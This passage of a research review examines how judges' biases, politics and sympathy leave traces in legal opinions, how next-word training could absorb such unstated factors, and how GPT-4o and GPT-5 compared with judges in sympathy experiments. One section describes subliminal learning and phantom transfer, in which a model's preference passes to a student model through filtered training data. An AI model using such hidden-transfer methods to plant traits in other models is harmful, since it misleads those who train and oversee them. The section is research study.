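Random assignment supports the claim that being assigned a high-slant judge changes the likely outcome. It does not show that the wording itself has any effect, and Ash and colleagues say they have no evidence that making judges use less stereotyped language would alter their decisions. Stereotyped wording is a sign of an attitude, which makes it a trace in the sense defined earlier, but the researchers needed a great deal of text already sorted by author to find it.

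### Racial associations and the trouble with standard tests

In *Racial Bias in Legal Language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) ran the association test on embeddings trained on more than a million state and federal appellate opinions. African American names were closer to unpleasant words, and European American names to pleasant ones. Because they pooled the opinions, their result describes American appellate writing as a whole. It cannot separate judges' attitudes from the kinds of cases in which each group's names appear.

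*Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* (Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr, 2022) used a corpus about ten times as large, over 12 million American opinions going back to 1650. It found the same racial pattern on the original test, with an effect size of 0.88, compared with 1.41 for general web text. The link between men and careers was almost as strong in opinions (1.75) as on the web (1.81).

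They also argue that the original test is poorly suited to legal text. It uses first names to identify race and sex, but an opinion usually gives a person's full name once and the surname after that. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on firing employees for being gay, the passage introducing the plaintiff calls him "Gerald Bostock" once and then "Mr. Bostock". Opinions also commonly print judges' full names next to their titles, and historically women have received only 12.3% of federal judicial appointments, so a test based on first names may partly measure who the judges were. Some names are also ambiguous, since "Virginia" may refer to a judge or a state. The test's pleasant and unpleasant words come from psychology experiments, whereas judges use other words to express approval and disapproval.

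Matthews and colleagues replaced the word lists. For race, they used surnames with an over 90% probability of belonging to one group, based on the 2010 census. For sex, they used pronouns and nouns such as "man" and "woman". They replaced the general pleasant and unpleasant words with words of legal approval and disapproval, such as "honorable" and "meritless", and added a list of outcomes such as "granted" and "denied".

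Some results changed with the word list. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames had a strong positive association on the general list and a strong negative one on the legal list. Hispanic surnames had a small negative association with unpleasant words but large ones with legal disapproval and with denial. Female words were slightly more "pleasant" than male words (an effect size of 0.20) but closer to "denied" (0.46). The choice of names also affected the results. Women came out as more pleasant when the test used judges' first names, and men did when it used the original list of names.

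The new lists also have problems. Most of the negative legal words, such as "meritless" and "untimely", describe arguments or filings, while many of the positive ones, such as "cheerful" and "affectionate", describe people. If people with certain surnames bring many appeals of a kind that courts usually reject, their names will end up near the negative words regardless of what judges think of them. The outcome list treats "affirmed" as favorable and "vacated" as unfavorable, but a defendant whose conviction the court vacates has won, and the embeddings do not record which party asked for what.

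Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, found that measured gender bias depends heavily on the word lists used. She analyzed 6.7 million state cases from the Caselaw Access Project, taking her employment words from one influential study and her gender words from another. The word embedding of these cases associated men with employment by only 0.03, less than half the standard deviation for ordinary words. When she used only some of the listed words, the association reversed. One likely reason is that the gender list included "mother", "daughter" and "aunt", which are family words as well as female ones.

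She then built lists from the opinions themselves, starting with the 250 words most typical of sentences about men and the 250 most typical of sentences about women. Every employment word was on the male list and every family word was on the female list. With these lists, the link between men and employment rose to 0.19 and the link between women and family to 0.22, both more than two standard deviations from the average. Part of that increase follows from the method, because words chosen because they appear in sentences about men are likely to lie near male words in the embedding.

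The results of such tests also depend on when the opinions were written. When Baker Gillis repeated her analysis for each five-year period of the past century, the bias against women weakened at about the same rate as women entered the workforce. Judges' attitudes may have changed, or the opinions may have reported disputes in which more women had jobs. Either explanation could also account for the high slant of older circuit court judges, who served when fewer women worked.

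However, old opinions do not account for all of the bias. Matthews and colleagues dropped older cases in steps, starting with all opinions since 1865 and ending with only those from 2000 to 2020. African American and Hispanic surnames kept moderate to large negative associations at every step, and the link between men and careers also persisted. A developer who trained only on recent opinions to avoid outdated law would therefore keep these associations. The associations also varied by area of law. The link between men and careers was strong in all seven areas they examined, but the link between women and denial was missing in criminal law. This variation would be harder to explain if judges' attitudes alone produced the associations.

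### Party in prose and citations

Judges' opinions also carry traces of their political party. Lu and Chen (*Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, 2024) trained models on 318,474 circuit opinions from 1891 to 2013 to predict whether each author was a Democrat or a Republican. To test the prose, they used three small language models on the first 512 words of each opinion, with the names of people and places replaced by generic labels. To test the use of precedent, they converted the network of citations between circuit opinions into lists of numbers and trained standard prediction models on those.

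The programs identified the party correctly about 70% of the time from the prose and 59% from the citations, when tested on opinions held back for that purpose. When the researchers assigned parties at random, accuracy fell to about 50%. Average predictability from prose rose toward 80% after 1950, while predictability from citations stayed low and fairly steady. Lu and Chen suggest that judges have more discretion in how they frame an argument than in which precedents they cite. The first 512 words of a full opinion usually cover the introduction and the beginning of the facts, so the programs must have found much of the difference before the main legal reasoning began.

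The 70% figure probably overstates how partisan the prose is. Because the researchers divided the opinions at random, opinions by one judge could fall in both the training and test sets. A program could then link a judge's habits of phrasing to that judge's party. The random-party comparison would rule this out only if each judge had the same random party in every opinion, which is unclear from the description of the method. Vocabulary can also indicate when an opinion was written, which makes the party easier to predict in periods when one party's appointees dominated the courts.

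Lu and Chen interpret predictability as motivated reasoning, meaning that judges unconsciously favor interpretations that suit their politics. Their evidence fits that account but does not establish it. Democratic and Republican appointees often vote differently, and the opening of an opinion may announce the result, so a program may be detecting party from the vote. Judges from the two parties may also openly argue for different theories of statutory interpretation, in which case the difference between them is partly a disagreement about law.

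The strength of the party trace also varies with the makeup of the panel and with political events. When a panel included judges from both parties, the prose was 3.2 percentage points less typical of the author's party and the citations 3.8 points less so, while dissenting votes rose by 0.6 points. Prose also became somewhat less partisan before midterm elections, but not before presidential ones. When a Supreme Court seat was open, the citations of judges on the president's shortlist became 1.7 points more partisan, with no clear change in their prose or votes. These results fit the idea that judges adjust their writing to their audience. An opinion from a mixed panel may therefore reveal less about its author's politics than one from a panel of the author's own party.

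Individual judges also leave patterns in their rulings that do not depend on vocabulary. Zambrano's custody models learned how each judge moved from the facts of a case to a result, without using the ruling's wording. A language model first reduced each ruling to a list of facts, such as what each parent requested, what the child preferred and whether there was a history of abuse. The best of the custody models predicted a single judge's rulings better than a general model did. However, the facts came from the rulings, so the judge's way of describing a family could still have influenced them. Each judge's data set was also small, with between 308 and 824 rulings, and the best score among 13 judges may be partly due to luck.

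### Economics training for judges

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the same judges before and after an economics course, because comparisons between different judges can always reflect unmeasured differences between them. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught the course to almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, voted more conservatively in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and admitted them in order of application, and the researchers found no earlier differences between attendees and other judges.

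This is stronger evidence than a correlation between wording and votes, because the course plausibly changed both. Economic vocabulary can therefore be a trace of a policy leaning, even if the words did not cause the rulings. But judges sometimes state that leaning openly. Lu and Chen give efficient breach as an example of a theory that circuit judges introduced. It holds that a party should be free to break a contract and pay damages if that is more efficient than performing it. A judge who relies on this theory is giving an explicit policy reason, and in some fields, such as antitrust, the law itself makes economic effects relevant. The harsher sentences are harder to explain as an application of such rules.

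### Political lean in legal scholarship

In *An Empirical Study of Political Bias in Legal Scholarship* (2015), Adam Chilton and Eric Posner compared law professors' political donations with the content of their articles. At elite law schools, Democratic donors tended to write liberal scholarship and Republican donors conservative scholarship. Lu and Chen cite a similar finding for economists, whose donations Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu predicted from the text of their academic articles.

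Unlike judges, who are assigned cases, law professors choose their subjects, so their politics can affect which decisions they write about as well as what they say. A correlation between professors' arguments and their political donations does not show that the arguments are wrong or insincere, since professors may donate to the party whose policies their research supports. But when a professor writes that a court was really protecting small tenants or big business, the professor's own politics may have influenced that reading, and a model trained on the article learns from both the reading and any political influence on it.

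## How next-word training can learn a factor no text states

To find traces of judges' attitudes and politics, researchers sorted opinions by author and looked up each author's sex, party or training. A language model gets no such labels in pretraining. It can still learn to respond to a hidden factor, because training rewards it for using anything in the earlier words that helps predict the later ones.

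### What the training loss rewards

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For a text of T words, the standard loss is

loss = −(1/T) × sum over t of log p(word t | words 1 to t−1)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability close to 0 adds a great deal.

Suppose many opinions read the same up to the word that gives the result, and the plaintiff wins in a share f of them. If the model gives a win the probability q, its average loss on that word is

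−f × log q − (1 − f) × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals f, so the model does best by predicting the actual win rate among cases with that text, regardless of why those plaintiffs won.

### Averaging over the hidden factor

Let y be the outcome, x the text so far, and u a factor that the text does not state, such as whether the judge finds the plaintiff sympathetic. Cases with the same text can differ in u, so their overall win rate is a weighted average:

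p(y|x) = sum over u of p(y|x,u) × p(u|x)

Here p(u|x) is the probability of each value of the hidden factor given the text, and p(y|x,u) is the probability of the outcome given both the text and the factor. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any u.

In 1,000 invented cases, the plaintiff gave notice late, as the shopkeeper did, and sympathy is legally irrelevant. Judges find 400 of the plaintiffs sympathetic, and 60% of those win. Of the other 600, 10% win. The word "widow" appears in 70% of the opinions about sympathetic plaintiffs and 10% of the opinions about the others, whether the plaintiff wins or loses.

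| Plaintiffs | Cases | Wins | Cases with "widow" | Wins with "widow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 400 | 240 | 280 | 168 |
| Not sympathetic | 600 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 340 | 174 |

Plaintiffs win 174 of the 340 cases with the word and 126 of the 660 without it, so the model should give a win a probability of 51% when the word appears and 19% when it doesn't. The formula also gives 51% for cases with the word. The word raises the probability that the plaintiff is sympathetic to 280/340, or 82%, and 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 10% = 51%. No opinion gives widowhood or sympathy as a reason for the result.

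The predictions depend on how judges use the word. If "widow" appears equally often in both groups, it carries no information about sympathy, and the model should predict 30% for every case. Sympathy would affect the judges as much as before, but a model could not learn this from the word.

Now suppose that judges write "widow" in 70% of the cases that sympathetic plaintiffs win and in no others. This could happen because judges usually write the statement of facts after reaching a result. The word then appears in 168 opinions, all of them wins, so the model should predict a 100% chance of winning when the word is present. Without the word, plaintiffs win 132 of 832 cases, or 16%. The model now overstates the factor, because a lawyer who typed "widow" into the description of an undecided case would get a prediction of certain victory, although sympathetic plaintiffs win only 60% of the time.

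Judges' writing habits alone could also produce the original predictions, as in the earlier example of long tenancies. If judges had never favored a sympathetic plaintiff but mentioned widowhood in 58% of wins and 24% of losses, a model would learn to predict the same 51% and 19%.

### Conditions for absorption

In the original example, where the word does not depend on the outcome, the formula reduces to

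p(win|x) = 10% + 50% × p(sympathetic|x)

The word raises the probability of sympathy from 18% to 82%, a difference of 64 points. Multiplying that difference by one half gives the 32-point gap between the two predictions. If either the difference or the multiplier is zero, there is no gap.

For a model to learn an unstated factor from next-word training, the factor must vary with outcomes. If sympathetic and unsympathetic plaintiffs both won 10% of the time, recognizing sympathetic plaintiffs would not help the model predict who wins. Nor would it help if the stated facts already settled the result. The text must also contain clues that make the factor more or less likely.

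The pattern must also appear often enough to learn. With 1,000 cases, the 32-point gap is about ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). With 20 cases, it is about one and a half times the standard error, so the word's apparent effect could easily be chance. Learning the pattern also reduces the loss only modestly. Using the word instead of predicting 30% for every case cuts the average loss on the result from 0.611 to 0.557, and the result may be one word in an opinion of several thousand.

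Finally, the user's description of the case must include the factor or a trace of it. Otherwise, a model that has learned the pattern cannot apply it.

These conditions make absorption possible but do not guarantee it. Training may not produce the best predictor, and a model that predicts how judges will treat a widow may not favor her when a user asks it to apply the rule. A failure at any of these steps could explain why sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's experiment.

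### Why a neutral summary can hide a learned factor

Suppose a user states the material facts of a late-notice case as lawyers learn to, giving the date in the lease, the date of the notice and the text of the renewal clause, but leaves out that the plaintiff is a widow. A model that treats this summary like an opinion without the word "widow" should predict 19%, and it should predict the same for an unsympathetic plaintiff with the same dates. A researcher who compared the two would find no difference and might conclude that the model had learned only the stated rule.

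The 19% is also wrong for a neutral summary by a user who leaves personal details out of every case, where the correct prediction is the overall rate of 30%. In the invented opinions, the absence of "widow" is evidence that the plaintiff is unsympathetic, but in this user's summaries it is not evidence either way. A judge who heard the same case would know whether the plaintiff was sympathetic, and would find for the plaintiff 60% of the time if so and 10% if not.

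A counterfactual edit that adds the omitted fact to the summary is a better test, but its result depends on how the researcher words the fact. The corpus may use the word "widow", while the researcher writes that the plaintiff's husband died last spring. A model that learned only the word might not change its output, but one that learned to recognize sympathetic plaintiffs probably would.

### Whether models infer the hidden factor

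A model can make the right predictions without separating p(u|x) from p(y|x,u), for example by linking certain words directly to certain outcomes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the hidden factor inside the network. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict symbols generated by artificial processes with hidden states. One simple process of this kind repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. The symbols don't state the current position in the cycle, but a model must infer it to predict well.

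An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. If η is the row of current probabilities and T(x) is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while producing symbol x, the update is

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

A similar calculation raises the probability of sympathy from 40% to 82% when "widow" appears. For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the network's internal activity, including on held-out inputs. The fit collapsed when they shuffled the pairing of probabilities and inputs. In another process, different probabilities for the hidden states sometimes lead to the same prediction of the next symbol. The network's internal activity still differed in these cases, but the distinction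 was only captured across its layers taken together.

These networks therefore learned more about the hidden process than the next symbol required. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found the same structure in recurrent networks, an older design. However, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some kinds of sequence, a next-word predictor can lack a full set of these probabilities at the point where it produces its output. Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they had chosen the processes, but nobody has a comparable list of hidden states for judicial opinions.

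Researchers have tested whether full-size language models can combine facts scattered across many training documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small, specialized data set) to predict distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No document named the city behind the label, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away. When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city, such as which food people commonly eat there.

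Their coin experiment is closer to the late-notice cases because the model had to learn a rate from individual outcomes. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin generally gave more weight to 80%, which let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. A gap between 60% and 10% would take far fewer cases to detect if the text marked the two groups clearly.

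Legal opinions don't clearly label extra-legal factors, and Treutlein and colleagues got much weaker results when they removed the labels. In one task, two unnamed arithmetic functions generated all the training examples, and the model had to identify both. It did better than chance but poorly overall. The researchers call this kind of inference unreliable and note that they built narrow data sets for it, whereas pretraining data is far more mixed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better still, but the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of other differences.

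The order of the text may also matter. When an opinion announces its result in the introduction, it trains a model to predict the facts from the result, but a user wants the model to predict the result from the facts. Treutlein and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on statements like "A is B" failed to learn that B is A. Their own models could sometimes work backward from a function's output to its input, perhaps because the functions were simple and the models could already invert them.

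Models also infer things about where a text comes from. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training text supports the reliable ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that Betley and colleagues (2025) called weird generalization, in which models fine-tuned on bird names from an earlier century sometimes adopted a persona from that period. If old judicial opinions have a similar effect, a model could learn outdated attitudes from legal vocabulary that does not express them. However, the bird-name models adopted the persona only some of the time, and a list of names is much more uniform than a legal corpus.

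### Signals hidden in model-written text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often named the teacher's animal as its favorite.

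Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the standing instructions that accompany each question. In one test, a student model favored wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training.

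*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that LoRA is necessary for subliminal learning. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time and a fully retrained one only 3%. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transferred the preference for cats strongly. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, students with large add-ons showed a weaker preference than students that had made two passes through 25,800. If legal training works in a similar way, repeating a few opinions about an unusual situation will teach a model less than adding more opinions about it.

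The most important limit for judges' attitudes is that subliminal transfer through numbers works mainly between closely related models. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen model. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one built on a Llama model did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also lists a shared starting point as a factor in the strength of transfer.

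This effect gives little reason to expect a model to pick up a judge's sympathies from text unrelated to them, because a judge is not a copy of a language model. But it could pass a trait from one model to a related model that trains on legal text the first one wrote, even if that text consisted entirely of legal analysis.

A related effect called phantom transfer is a closer parallel to judicial opinions because it occurs in ordinary prose and works across model families. In one example, a teacher model instructed to favor Catholicism answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the religion. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one remaining answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they filtered a new set of answers with a different model,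 students with the smallest add-on named Catholicism about half as often. That comparison comes from a single run, but it suggests that word choice carried part of the signal.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared biased answers with clean ones and tried to identify the topic of the bias from the difference in wording. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the answers and 0.46 when they did not. Different models appeared to express the same bias in different vocabulary. Judges may do the same, so a developer who deleted "widow" from every opinion might leave enough other words for a model to recognize a sympathetic plaintiff.

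### When an imitator learns a proxy

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. Pretraining on judicial opinions resembles imitation learning because the model learns to reproduce judges' decisions from an incomplete record of what the judges knew. Research on driving shows two ways such copying can fail.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a system that learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when it sees the light, which predicts the driver's braking very well in the recordings but is useless on the road, because nothing turns the light on until the system brakes. A system that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians and drives better. The first system can also see the pedestrians,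 but it relies on an effect of the decision instead of the cause. "Widow" plays the same role as the brake light if judges write it only after deciding for the plaintiff.

Testing the imitator on more recordings of the expert does not reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a simulated driving task in which a system given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them. When the two systems drove, the one with the history had about twice as many collisions. Similarly, a model's accuracy on held-out opinions does not show that it has learned what influenced the judges' decisions, because those opinions contain the same after-the-fact wording.

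*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a cause that the imitator can't see. A drone records the speeds and positions of cars from above, but it can't see the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also react to. In a simplified version, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the drone records, and the driver always responds correctly. An imitator that copies how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation chooses the wrong action half the time, so it scores 0.5 while the driver scores 1. Similarly, if opinions contained no trace of sympathy, a model that copied the judges' overall rate would decide for 30% of late-notice plaintiffs, as the judges did, but sympathetic and unsympathetic plaintiffs would win equally often.

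Zhang and colleagues also prove when copying can work despite hidden causes. The imitator must be able to observe enough that no remaining hidden factor affects both the expert's action and, by another route, how good the result is. In the driving example, copying would succeed if the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect whether braking was right.

Whether a missing factor matters in law therefore depends on the standard for a good decision. If sympathy is extra-legal, a model without the details that arouse it could follow the law as often as the judges do, though not in the same cases, provided the text contains the legally relevant facts. But if the court has an equitable power to excuse hardship, those details are relevant to the correct result, and a model without them will do worse than the judges.

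Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish causes that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. A plaintiff's manner on the witness stand would be a cause that only the judge sees. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested imitators in simulated tasks that they designed to include hidden causes. Every method that ignored causal structure failed to learn meaningful behavior, but results from tasks designed this way do not show how often ordinary legal training fails.

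When a factor leaves an imperfect trace in the record, an imitator learns a proxy, something in the record that stands in for it. In the original late-notice example, "widow" is a useful proxy, but 60 of the 340 plaintiffs it describes are not sympathetic. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output, could reveal that the model relies on "widow". Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied such a method to models trained on American case law. But a high score for "widow" would not show whether the model had learned the word or the sympathy behind it.

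A researcher can separate the two by changing them independently. One description might feature a wealthy widow who delayed her notice to put pressure on a struggling landlord, and another might feature a man who missed the deadline while caring for his dying son. A model that learned the word would favor the widow, while one that learned what judges find sympathetic would favor the father. De Haan and colleagues address the brake-light problem in the same way, by changing what the system or the expert sees and using the expert's response or the system's performance to find the real causes.

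## Sympathy for a party: experiments with judges and models

The most direct way to test whether sympathy changes decisions is to give many judges the same legal question and change only the party. Researchers did this with human judges before they tried it on language models. This section starts with the human results because a model that ignores sympathy differs from judges only if sympathy affects judges in the same case.

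### The war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges (they report 31 in later work) to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had up to 55 minutes and worked from realistic briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the trial court's judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision.

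The defendant was the most senior officer in his country's army. He had supplied ammunition, fuel and personnel to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not directed this way, so the judges had to acquit him if the law required it.

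Spamann and Klöhn used a 2 × 2 design, varying the defendant and one other factor independently and giving each judge one of the four combinations. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret at the bloodshed. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a party called United Serbia. The prosecution quoted him as telling the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A defendant's remorse or later politics may affect his sentence, but they have no bearing on whether he aided a crime.

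The other was the earlier decision. In *Šainović*, the tribunal expressly rejected the requirement of specific direction. In *Vasiljević*, it included the requirement in a description of aiding and abetting, but only while explaining a different form of liability. Neither decision settled the appeal, because the judges could distinguish *Šainović* on its facts and treat the mention in *Vasiljević* as a passing remark.

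The *Online Appendix* to the study lists each judge's vote. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction. The figure for Vuković with the unfavorable precedent follows from the total of 32 judges and the published gap of 45 percentage points between the defendants.

| Defendant | Precedent favors him | Precedent is against him | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
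| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected it to matter more than the defendant's character.

The size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. Three judges voted to reverse but gave reasons for upholding the conviction, so they probably entered the wrong vote. Two others, both assigned Horvat, voted to reverse without giving reasons. One wrote that there was not enough time to form a judgment, and the other left the space blank. Correcting the three votes reduces the gap to about 40 points. Leaving out the other two judges as well reduces it to about 33 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

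Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics, but at least one judge referred to Horvat's remorse and upheld his conviction anyway. The judges found legal grounds for setting aside precedents that went against their decisions. One judge who reversed Horvat's conviction wrote that there was enough disagreement about specific direction to treat the question as open, although *Šainović* had rejected the requirement. Of the eight judges who had Vuković's case and the favorable precedent, five mentioned the precedent and declined to follow it. Two judges rejected the same precedent in Horvat's case, so judges could argue against following it in either defendant's case.

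These short opinions are a small example of a factor that affects outcomes but is almost absent from the reasoning. They contain little about sympathy, but a model trained on them could still learn that Vuković loses more often than Horvat in opinions that name them.

The experiment produced very different results with law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn's 2023 working paper reports that the students also differed from the judges in how they moved through the documents and in the reasons they wrote.

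### How far the effect extends to other judges and cases

In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended the war-crimes experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the original American judges. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the American gap was about 45 points, the Americans account for roughly half of the nine-point difference, and the gap in the other six countries was only about five points. The effect of precedent was five or six points and could easily be chance.

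Better evidence comes from experiments that gave shorter cases to many more judges. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports six of these, run at judges' meetings. In one, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Some read that a drug cartel had hired him to find someone who had stolen its money, and others that he was a father trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His reason for entering the country is not part of the definition of forgery.

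Among judges who read about the father, 44% (102 of 234) ruled that he had committed forgery, compared with 60% (154 of 257) of those who read about the cartel's man (p = 0.0003). The gap was 22 points among female judges and 14 among male judges, while the judges' political party made no detectable difference. Some of the federal judges also chose a sentence, and they gave the father less time. This is legally defensible because a defendant's motive can matter at sentencing. But although these judges could have expressed all their sympathy through the sentence, it still affected their reading of the statute.

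Wistrich and colleagues point out that most judges would probably have ruled the same way in both versions. The defendants were very different, but the share of adverse rulings differed by only 16 percentage points.

Their second experiment concerned a driver caught with marijuana. A fictional law gave him a defense if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would help him. He had obtained the doctor's statement only after his arrest, so the judges had to decide whether it was good enough. They dismissed the charges 54% of the time when the defendant was an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, and 84% of the time when he was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer.

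This test isolates sympathy less well than the forgery case. The law covered a "serious or debilitating" condition, and the doctor described the younger man's seizures as mild and not debilitating. A judge could therefore have treated the difference as legally relevant, even though the question was about timing. The effect also varied between groups of judges. New York criminal judges dismissed the charges 38% of the time for the younger man and 81% for the older one, while the rates for Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials were 74% and 76%.

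The results support a moderate realist claim. Legally irrelevant sympathy changes some judges' answers to questions of law, but the effect depends on the case and on the judges. The 45-point gap in the original war-crimes experiment is a poor benchmark for models because larger studies of judges found much smaller effects.

### GPT-4o on the same appeal

Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o under conditions close to those of the original experiment. Its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant, so Posner and Saran called it a formalist judge. In this respect, GPT-4o resembled the students more than the judges.

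Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the assistant Claude drafted and they lightly edited, one approach was to ask GPT-4o how a panel of judges would rule, and another was to tell it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o still followed the law, and when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of their paper reports "little success" with these prompts, and the later abstract reports none.

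Changing the defendant did not change GPT-4o's decision, so in this case the model does not meet the behavioral part of the definition of absorption. At least some of its answers discussed the cue, so the information was available to the model, but it either did not use the information or used it too little to change the result.

The experiment does not support the summary's further suggestion that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Architecture is the design of the network, which a base model shares with the assistant built from it. Testing one finished assistant cannot show whether its formalism comes from that design, the texts it learned from or its post-training. The failure of several prompts shows only that those prompts were not enough to change it.

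Posner and Saran do not claim that following the law more closely made GPT-4o the better judge. They note that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges, although the students' decisions followed a pattern similar to GPT-4o's.

### GPT-5 on a car accident

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a civil case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had written for an experiment with 61 federal judges. In the case, as the legal blogger Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is injured in a car accident after accepting a ride from a friend. The legal problem is choice of law, or which state's law applies when a dispute has connections to more than one.

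Courts can decide which state's law applies by using a rule or a standard. Under a rule, they might apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a standard, they might apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which requires the judge to weigh facts such as where the parties live and where they became friends. The experiment varied whether judges had a rule or a standard, where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

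The human results gave little support to either formalists or realists. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that rules constrained them more than standards did. It found no evidence of a sympathy effect. But with only about thirty judges for each version of the parties, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the forgery case.

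GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said in his 2026 lecture that human judges were inconsistent on the same problem and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. But "correct" is easier to define under a rule than under a standard. If a standard requires judges to weigh several connections, two judges may reasonably reach different results, and a scoring system that accepts only one answer will mark one of them wrong. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows that its answers matched the researchers' reading of the law, which may not be the only reasonable one.

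A model with a perfect score can't have favored the more sympathetic party in any version. But Klerman and Spamann found no such favoritism in the judges either, so this experiment shows a large difference in consistency but provides no evidence that GPT-5 is less susceptible to sympathy than they are. The main evidence for a difference in sympathy comes from the war-crimes appeal.

### Other explanations for a formalist result

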